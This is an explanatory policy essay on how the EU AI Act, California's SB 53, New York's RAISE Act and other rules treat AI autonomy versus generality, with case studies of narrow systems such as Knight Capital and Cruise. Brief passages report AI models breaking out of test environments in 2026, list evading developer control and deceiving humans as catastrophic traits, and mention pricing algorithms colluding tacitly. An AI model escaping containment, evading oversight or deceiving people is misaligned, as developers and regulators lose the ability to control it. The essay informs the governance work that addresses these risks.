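AI laws mention autonomy more often than they use it to trigger duties. A property can appear in a law's definitions, in a list of factors for officials to weigh, or in the condition that triggers a duty, and only the last of these works as a threshold. In the EU AI Act, autonomy appears in the definitions and the lists of factors, but the strictest rules for AI models depend on generality and training compute.

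### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

| Where autonomy appears | What officials consider | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 3, definition of an AI system** | Whether the system operates with some level of autonomy | Helps decide whether the Act covers the system at all |
| **Article 7, adding high-risk uses** | How far the system acts autonomously, and whether a person can override it | One of eleven factors |
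| **Annex XIII, designating models with systemic risk** | The model's "level of autonomy" | Part of one of seven criteria |

The Act's definition of an AI system sets a very low bar for autonomy. The European Commission quotes the definition in its answers to common questions about the Act: an AI system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. A recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act) describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement. A film recommender is autonomous enough if staff don't pick each film. A program that only follows rules written by people falls outside the definition however independently it runs, because it doesn't infer anything.

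The EU AI Act classifies most high-risk systems by their use. Its list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, including employment and law enforcement. A program that ranks job applicants is on the list whether it runs on its own or only when a recruiter starts it. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for these uses to December 2027.

The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the eight areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of a use already listed. Suppose it is considering software that moves pupils between classes. A version that makes changes a teacher can't reverse would be a stronger candidate than one that only suggests them. The eleven factors the Commission considers don't include how many other things the software can do. Once the use is on the list, though, both versions start out as high-risk.

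An exception in Article 6 comes closer to testing autonomy, although it doesn't use the word. A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The outcome depends partly on how much of the decision a person still makes. The exception never applies to systems that profile people, so it probably doesn't cover the program that ranks applicants.

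### The trigger for general-purpose models

The Act's rules for models start from generality. Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The provider of such a model must document it and publish a summary of the training data. If the model also poses systemic risk, the provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

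According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model falls in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides, based on the criteria in Annex XIII, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

Those criteria include the model's size, its training data, its compute and how many people and businesses use it. A single criterion covers autonomy, the number of tasks the model can do, its ability to learn new ones and the tools it can use. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment, so no autonomy score decides the outcome on its own. However, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", and EY (2025) notes that the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold.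 A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that could run a cyberattack alone for days would be an obvious candidate for designation.

But the Commission can only designate a model that is already general-purpose. A model that had the same hacking ability but could do nothing else would not qualify, however autonomous it was.

### Large models that are too narrow

"Significant generality" is hard to apply without a number. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission therefore gave an indication that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines also give a common approximation for training compute:

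compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the indication. Training one with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the systemic-risk threshold.

A model that meets the indicative criterion still doesn't count as general-purpose if it is clearly narrow. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech. It generates text and used ten times the indicated compute, but it can only transcribe. Models trained with that much compute to play chess or video games, or to model the weather, aren't general-purpose either.

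The Commission's examples show that autonomy matters little to the classification. A chess model chooses every move without human approval and a transcription model makes no such choices, yet the Commission excludes both because they are narrow. This is sensible for these models, which are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the same reasoning would also exclude a large narrow model that could cause one.

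The compute formula also stays the same when someone connects a finished model to a browser or a company's servers. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Writing a scaffold takes no training compute, so a company could turn a chat model into an agent that runs for days without taking on any of the duties for general-purpose models. It might still have duties as the provider of an AI system, depending on how the agent is used.

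The EU has not changed these thresholds in response to agents. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend them when technical progress makes this necessary, but the text as of 27 July 2026 still has the 10^25 figure, and the Digital Omnibus did not amend it. The Commission says agents are not a separate category, because the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, but it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

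### Autonomy in the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and it treats autonomy in more detail than the Act does.

The chapter lists sources of risk for developers to consider. One list covers what a model can do, including operating autonomously, planning over long periods and learning new tasks. Another covers the conditions it works under, including its access to tools and the level of human oversight. The Code therefore separates a model's ability to act autonomously from how much autonomy it is given, and lists the ability to learn new tasks, which is closer to generality, separately from both.

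A developer has to use these lists when it analyses four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Suppose a developer plans to let a model manage the company's computer network. The model's tools and lack of supervision would belong in the analysis of loss of control, even if the model had passed the same tests as a chat-only version. The developer might respond by restricting the model's access.

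But the Code doesn't set a level of autonomy at which any safeguard becomes compulsory. Developers define risk tiers in their own frameworks, mainly in terms of capabilities, and decide which safeguards go with each. Two signatories could set different thresholds for autonomous operation and both comply. The Code makes autonomy part of how a developer manages a model that the Act already covers.

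### Models still in testing

The Act's duties for general-purpose models also depend on whether a model has reached the market, because the definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". After models from several companies broke out of their test environments in 2026, lawyers disagreed about whether this exclusion left the most dangerous period unregulated.

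Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the drafters of the EU AI Act had finished products in mind, not models in internal tests that their developers don't intend to release. Article 2 supports this reading because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. A developer whose model unexpectedly escapes from a closed test could argue that it never planned a real-world trial.

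The Commission takes the opposite view, that the duties cover a model's whole lifecycle from the start of pre-training, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that models never released to the public may fall under the Act. Recital 97 gives this reading some support, because it exempts certain purely internal uses of ordinary general-purpose models but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles.

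The Commission's reading works best for a model that the developer later releases. Suppose a company starts training two models in January and both escape from tests in May. It releases one in September and abandons the other. The lifecycle rule could cover the first model from January, but it is much less clear that the Act ever covered the second. The company may not know in May which model it will release, and a duty to contain a model during testing is of little use if nobody can tell until September whether it applied.

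Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how far the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can use its powers on unreleased models. But officials seem to treat some testing incidents as covered, since Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report on one in May. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the later breach of the AI company Hugging Face was also reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

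The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By the end of August, the Office had sent requests for information to more than 30 providers, including questions about how they protect their models and whether they allow independent testing.

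Recalling a model from the market has no effect if the model was never released there. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could instead cut off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems. This would directly limit the model's permitted autonomy, and it would suit a model in testing better than a recall would. It would still depend on the Commission winning the argument about when the Act begins to apply.

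### California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, also tests for breadth first. It covers "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

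As Huxiu notes, the compute total includes retraining. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and 2 × 10^25 on later improvements, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model crosses the threshold. Training a model to work as an agent could therefore push it over, but so could any other training that used as much compute.

SB 53 mentions autonomy twice. Its definition of an AI model, much like the EU's definition of an AI system, refers to varying levels of autonomy. Autonomy matters more in the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways.

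| How the model contributes | Does it have to act without meaningful human oversight? |
|---|---|
| **Gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon** | No |
| **Carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it** | Yes |
| **Evades the control of its developer or user** | Not stated, but evading control implies it |

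This is a sensible use of autonomy, because autonomy matters for some harms and not for others. But the definition only determines which risks the developer of a frontier model has to assess. A general agent trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could carry out cyberattacks alone and still not be a frontier model, while a chat model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be one even without tools.

SB 53 addresses unreleased models more clearly than the EU AI Act. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models. But many of the disclosure duties still depend on deployment. Huxiu contrasts this with an Illinois law whose triggers explicitly include development.

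New York's RAISE Act originally gave autonomy a more direct role. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 counted a frontier model acting autonomously, in a way no user had requested, as a reportable safety incident if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's SB 53. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has essentially the same definition of a frontier model as SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the same revenue threshold for large developers. It gives these developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

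### A lower threshold for biology

A compute threshold can be lower for specialised models than for general ones, as it was in an earlier American rule. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

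The drafters set the lower compute threshold because a model that designs proteins needs far less compute than a chat model, and someone might use it to make a pathogen more harmful. Such a model can be completely passive, since a laboratory has to make whatever it designs. The threshold therefore tracked neither autonomy nor generality.

The order was not entirely consistent. Its lower threshold implied that narrow models could matter, but it imposed the reporting duty on developers of "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as trained on broad data and useful in a wide range of contexts. A pure protein model would probably meet neither condition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an equivalent lower threshold.

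### Banning superintelligence and its precursors

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not passed, but it would go much further than any of these laws. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of a superintelligent system. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

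The first definition depends on breadth and skill. A model that met it would be illegal even if it only answered questions and a human reviewed every answer. The second depends on a specific harm, taking power, which would presumably require a good deal of autonomy. Because meeting either definition is enough, a passive general system and a narrower one capable of taking power would both be illegal.

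The bill would also ban systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and self-modification.

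None of these five traits requires a system to be general. A narrow program that designed pathogens would have one of them, as would a hacking agent with no other skills. The system doesn't have to be autonomous either, since a chat model can deceive its user or explain how to make a weapon. The list treats each ability as dangerous by itself, much as the highest-score rule of Liu and colleagues does.

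The drawback is that the ban might cover a great many systems. Reason magazine argues that it would outlaw models already in use, and quotes the sponsors' claim that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The criticism seems right on the wording it quotes, because a model that automates research would qualify even if one disputes that today's acceleration of research is "great". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The precursor rule would need to set minimum levels for the traits to be consistent with that statement, because a model that can deceive one user in a game differs greatly from one that can deceive its developer about a security test. Setting these levels is more important because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

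### Guidance in Singapore and China

In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary and applies to organisations that deploy agents. It recommends that they assess an agent's autonomy separately from the actions its tools allow. It also recommends considering whether the agent handles sensitive data, whether its actions are reversible and how well the task tolerates mistakes.

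Suppose a company has two agents built on the same model. One has little autonomy and follows a fixed procedure to pay approved invoices. The other has more autonomy, since it decides which reports to read before writing a summary, but it changes nothing. Under the framework, the company would probably require approval for large payments by the first agent and let the second run unattended. Measuring the model's generality wouldn't help with either decision because the result would be the same for both agents.

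China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, grades risk by a system's area of application, level of intelligence and scale of use. It has no separate criterion for autonomy. An official could consider autonomy under intelligence, or under application if, for example, the system controls a power grid. Scale is a useful criterion because a modest error can do great harm when millions of people rely on the same system, and neither autonomy nor generality measures how many people use it. Like Singapore's framework, this is guidance and doesn't impose penalties.

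### Which laws separate the two properties

| Law, bill or framework | Main test | How autonomy counts | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU rules for high-risk uses** | Use in a listed area | A factor when the Commission adds uses | Apart from generality |
| **EU rules for general-purpose models** | Breadth, then compute or designation | A factor in designation | Lists both, acts mainly on breadth and compute |
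| **SB 53 and the RAISE Act** | Breadth, compute and revenue | Part of some catastrophic risks | Lists both, acts on breadth and compute |
| **2023 executive order** | Compute, with a lower figure for biology | Evading human control is one listed danger | Lists both, acts on compute |
| **Superintelligence bill, precursor traits** | Any one listed ability | Only where an ability involves it | Apart from generality |
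| **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** | Its description of superintelligence | Required together with breadth | Conflates them |
| **Singapore's framework** | Several features of the deployment | A factor of its own | Apart from generality |
| **China's framework** | Application, intelligence and scale | No separate criterion | Measures neither directly |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill that would create a federal testing programme, is the clearest case of conflating autonomy with generality. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises the bill's description of superintelligence as a system that can work alone for long stretches, think at least as well as people in most fields, and perhaps rewrite itself to escape control. A system that could work alone for long stretches and rewrite itself to escape control, but was only good at hacking, would not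 fit this description.

The EU's designation route conflates autonomy and generality to a lesser degree, because the Commission can consider a model's autonomy only after the model has qualified as general. The Commission could still give autonomy a great deal of weight for those models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't allow that, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can't count as a frontier model under either law, however autonomous it is.

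These laws also give developers little reward for limiting autonomy, which Aguirre's proposal was meant to provide. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and never lets it use tools has the same status under SB 53 as a competitor that sells an equivalent model as an agent. In the EU, the company could try to persuade the Commission that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. But it would have to make that case even though the company, or anyone who stole the weights, could later make the model more autonomous.

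## Whether narrow autonomous systems escape the thresholds

Thresholds that first require generality exclude trading programs, driverless cars and most weapons. This exclusion is a problem only if no other rules cover those systems. Finance, road transport and a few other fields have their own rules for systems that act alone, and some of those rules are older than the language models that AI thresholds target. Fields without their own regulator have much less protection.

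### Trading programs

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, sent out unwanted orders for 45 minutes and lost the company more than $460 million. The program, an order router called SMARS, could only split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. Nobody approved the orders it sent.

The failure originated nine years earlier, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order settling the case.

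1. **2003.** Knight stopped using a feature of SMARS called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. **2005.** Programmers moved the function that counted completed trades, which had told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody tested Power Peg afterwards.
3. **Late July 2012.** Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
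4. **8:01 a.m. on 1 August.** Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Staff received 97 of them before the market opened and didn't act on them.
5. **9:30 a.m.** The market opened, and customers' orders switched on the old code on the eighth server. Without a working count, it kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold what the customers wanted.
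6. **The attempted repair.** Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so the old code began running on those as well.

Knight's SMARS system made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

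People were supervising SMARS but had no quick way to stop it. Senior staff saw unwanted shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The company ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, more than 3,000 times the limit.

No threshold on general capability would have covered SMARS. It probably wouldn't count as AI under the EU AI Act, because it only followed rules that people had written. The market-access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), did cover it, because the rule applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange, whether a person or a program chooses the trades. The broker must have controls that reject orders that exceed a preset financial limit or look mistaken or duplicated. Its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

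Knight broke this rule and paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under it (SEC, 2013). The case is weak evidence for extending AI thresholds to trading programs, because the regulator already required the kind of limit that would have stopped the losses early, and Knight might have neglected a second set of duties too.

### Europe's test for algorithmic trading

The EU's rule on algorithmic trading uses autonomy as a trigger. *Article 17 Algorithmic trading*, part of the investment law MiFID II, requires firms that trade by algorithm to test and monitor their systems, set trading limits, prevent mistaken orders and notify regulators. The glossary entry *algorithmic trading*, from the UK regulator FCA, reproduces the definition, which covers trading in which an algorithm decides something about the order, such as its price or timing, with "limited or no human intervention".

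In practice, a system needs very little autonomy to qualify as algorithmic trading. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* gives the UK version of the detailed test, under which a system qualifies if it makes decisions at any stage of creating, routing or executing an order. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, goes further in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A firm is still trading by algorithm if a program chose the price, quantity or timing, even if a trader has to authorise every order. Splitting large orders into smaller ones also counts, so the rule would cover a program like SMARS.

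The 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets is a good reason not to give much credit for human approval. UK regulators later found that a Citigroup trader in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but had created an order for $444 billion. The trader dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, but a trading algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

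ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders but let them continue, from hard blocks, which traders can't override on their own. Only hard blocks are compulsory. An early draft of the EU's technical standard, *RTS 6* (2015), also called for a "kill functionality" that withdraws a firm's outstanding orders. None of these controls depends on how intelligent or general the program is. ESMA notes that the AI Act doesn't currently list AI-based trading as a high-risk use, so financial rules are still the main constraint on it.

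### Driverless taxis

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise said the taxi had classified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, but a human driver might have realised that someone was under the car.

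California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Cruise then recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (ABC7 News, *NHTSA*, 2024). Cruise also agreed to pay the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, *NHTSA*, 2024).

The DMV complained that Cruise hadn't told it about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the state's utilities regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Staff intended to rely on a full video to show what happened, but internet problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Regulators had no driver to interview, so they depended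 heavily on the company's records. An AI threshold based on autonomy would have the same weakness if companies supplied the evidence.

Waymo's car would also escape a general-capability threshold, but it needs permission to operate in California. The DMV issues permits for testing and deployment, and the utilities regulator separately approves passenger services. In August 2026, the utilities regulator let Waymo expand across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). These are deployment thresholds, because Waymo needs approval for where the car operates as well as for the car itself.

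California is still adding rules as problems appear. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes a law with fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. From 2028, the law will also require companies to provide stronger support from human operators. The DMV has also begun accepting applications for driverless heavy trucks, and CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* reports that the union is challenging this in court. Little in these rules would apply to a developer of general models, but they address the harms that driverless vehicles have caused.

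### Weapons

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The operators could have prevented the launch. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust it.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before development and again before troops use it. Its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The definition doesn't require the weapon to be general or even to use AI, so a simple system can qualify.

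However, some very autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. They include supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, when waiting for approval could lead to deaths. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably be exempt, although it would still need testing. The directive is also a much weaker constraint than a rule enforced by an outside regulator, because the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own policy. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to these weapons because it excludes military systems.

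No binding international treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has been drafting possible elements of one under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and is due to finish by the convention's 2026 review conference. Its working text defines the weapons by whether they select and attack targets without human intervention. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further consultations, with Russia among those opposed, but its resolutions don't bind governments.

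### Automated decisions about people

In the late 2010s, an Australian government program known as Robodebt compared people's welfare payments with their tax records and sent demands for repayment with little human checking. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six. The program would calculate their income as A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year and record an overpayment. In 2020, the government agreed to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts.

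The program did only simple arithmetic, so neither a generality test nor a compute threshold would have covered it, but a rule based on human involvement could have. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects. A demand to repay benefits would count as such a decision. Article 22 allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but requires safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to have a human review the decision.

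Article 22 of the GDPR has a much higher threshold for autonomy than MiFID II. If an employee genuinely considers each case, the decision is no longer solely automated, whereas under MiFID II a trader's approval doesn't exempt a trading program. This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who approves whatever the program recommends. EU data-protection authorities have said that token involvement doesn't count, but an outsider can't easily tell a careful reviewer from a careless one.

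The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A system that officially only gives advice can therefore fall under Article 22. The ruling addresses the drift from advice to decision that Engin and Hand describe.

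### Hacking agents built on small models

Building a hacking agent doesn't require a permit, and no regulator has a role like the DMV's for such agents. Criminal law can punish an attacker afterwards, and companies in some industries have to protect their networks.

In *Hackphyr* (2024), Rigaki, Catania and Garcia took a small model with public weights, trained it further on security tasks and connected it to software tools. The model has 7 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card. In a simulated network, it performed about as well as GPT-4, a much larger model. This shows that specialised training can make up for much of a difference in size. The simulation was far simpler than a company's real network, so the result doesn't show that such an agent could defeat good defences.

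Such an agent would be far below the thresholds. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the Commission's formula.

| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Relevant threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training the original model** | 7.2 × 10^23 | 10^25 for systemic risk in the EU | About 14 times too low |
| **Training the original model** | 7.2 × 10^23 | 10^26 in California and New York | About 140 times too low |
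| **Further training on 1 billion tokens** | 4.8 × 10^19 | 2.4 × 10^23 to count as a new model in the EU | 5,000 times too low |

The original model is large enough to count as general-purpose in the EU, so Meta would have some duties for it. But the person who turned it into a hacking agent would normally have none as a model provider. The further training may also make the agent worse at everything else, which would make it even less likely to pass a test of generality.

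A threshold on hacking ability, such as OpenAI's top cyber tier, would suit this agent better because it doesn't require breadth. But OpenAI's tier applies only to its own models, and an anonymous programmer has no safety framework. The best time to test is probably before a developer releases the underlying model's weights, when no one has built the agent yet. OpenAI did something like this in 2025 before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it did not reach the company's High threshold. Other developers could do the same, although a test can't anticipate every method that people will use after release.

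### Biological design tools

A biological design tool proposes new proteins or DNA sequences with properties that a scientist requests. It is usually narrow and has almost no autonomy, but someone might use one to make a pathogen more dangerous, a risk the 2023 executive order recognised.

ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. This is a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and ESM3 probably isn't general-purpose because it generates proteins instead of language. It was above the biology threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI, but that threshold no longer applies. A threshold on autonomy would also miss ESM3, because its autonomy score would be close to zero. That score would describe the tool correctly but wouldn't indicate the danger.

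Many companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, which provides one safeguard. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After developers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. This is encouraging, but the safeguard depends on companies screening their orders and on someone finding each weakness before an attacker does.

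A harm-specific threshold is the natural choice for these tools. The main difficulty is again measuring the added risk. A tool that only a few experts can use might barely increase the number of people capable of an attack, but make an attack by one of those experts much worse.

### Groups of narrow agents

A group of agents may reach a threshold even if each agent is too narrow to reach it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of individually less capable agents. For a financial report, for example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

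Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to encourage such groups, because a specialist is often cheaper to run than the most capable general model. Shared communication standards also make it easier for agents from different companies to work together. The group's abilities could grow suddenly if someone introduced a better coordinator, even though nobody had retrained any specialist. If a regulator had tested each specialist separately, this change would not prompt a new test.

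Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. A monitor could track the hardest tasks that groups complete and look for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. But a threshold may not work well even with this data, because a group could become general gradually. They would therefore also monitor how fast a group's abilities are growing.

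Tomašev and colleagues would have agents trade services inside a controlled market, where each agent has an identity linked to a legal owner and a permanent record of its actions. Circuit breakers would slow or stop activity if, for example, transactions between agents suddenly surged. They think a group of agents in this market might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because the agents' interactions would be visible. But this applies only to agents that stay in the market and communicate through it. They also note that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by observing one another, without exchanging messages.

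The patchwork is still a hypothesis about large future networks, and it may be easier to catch than it seems. As with Drexler's services, the coordinator may need broad abilities, and if so, a test of generality could cover it. But groups of narrow programs have already caused harm. In the US flash crash of May 2010, trading programs at many firms reacted to one another without becoming more general, and share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

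It is also unclear who would be responsible for a group whose agents belong to different companies. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in legal liability for agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. A threshold for groups would need to specify who must act when a group crosses it.

### Four rules applied to six systems

The table compares four kinds of rule. "Generality plus compute" is the EU's systemic-risk test, with its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The three-factor count, from the Future of Life Institute, counts strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. The harm-specific tier covers catastrophic biological and cyber risks and, unlike today's company frameworks, is assumed to apply to every developer. The last column shows whether the system's own field already has a suitable rule.

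| System | Generality plus compute | Three-factor count | Harm-specific tier | Sector rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trading program** | Missed | Tier 1 | Missed | Covered |
| **Driverless taxi** | Missed | Tier 1 or 2 | Missed | Covered |
| **Expert-level cyber agent on a small model** | Missed | Tier 2 | Covered, if someone tests it | Missed |
| **Biological design tool** | Missed | Tier 1 | Covered, if it adds enough risk | Partly covered, by DNA screening |
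| **Large chat model without tools** | Covered | Tier 2 | Covered, if it gives dangerous help | Missed |
| **Frontier coding agent** | Covered | Tier 3 | Covered, if it is good enough at hacking | Missed |

A rule that requires both generality and high compute misses the first four systems. The trading program, taxi and biological tool are too narrow, while the cyber agent's underlying model took too little compute. Missing the trading program and the taxi does little harm because financial and transport regulators cover them. Missing the cyber agent and the biological tool is more serious. The rule may also catch the chat model needlessly, if the model gives no dangerous help and its developer prevents people from connecting it to tools.

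The three-factor count is the only rule that covers all six systems. It puts the cyber agent in tier 2 whether or not the agent counts as general. If the agent is narrow, it is strong in autonomy and in intelligence, which the institute then judges by the agent's best task. If it is general, it is strong in autonomy and generality but probably weak in intelligence, which the institute then judges across a broad range of tasks. Someone still has to find and classify the agent before the rule can apply. The count also weights the three properties equally, so a hobbyist's bot trading with $100 would need the same kind of safety audit as a dangerous biological tool, which seems unnecessary for the bot.

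The harm-specific tier misses the trading program and the taxi because it doesn't cover financial losses or road accidents. Adding those harms would fix this, but would mostly duplicate existing rules. The tier also catches some systems needlessly because their skills have both good and bad uses. For example, a security team's agent that only looks for flaws in the team's own software might reach the cyber tier, even though its permissions prevent it from accessing anyone else's software.

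Sector rules don't cover the cyber agent, the chat model or the coding agent because none of them belongs to a single regulated field. Sector rules can also cover more than they need to. Under ESMA's interpretation, a firm has to test a program that only splits up orders, even if a trader approves each one. ESMA does allow less extensive testing for simpler systems.

### Whether narrow systems have limited reach

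A defender of general-capability thresholds could reply that missing these systems doesn't matter much because a narrow system can't cause a catastrophe. Knight lost less than half of the $1 billion that California's SB 53 uses to define catastrophic damage, and the Cruise taxi injured one person. Aguirre similarly argues that a narrow system may surprise people, but only within its scope.

A system's scope is the range of tasks it can do, while its reach depends on what it is connected to and how many copies are running. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread by itself from computer to computer, destroying data. It contained no AI and did little else, but US officials estimated the damage at $10 billion. It spread so far because many companies had the same weaknesses and their networks were connected.

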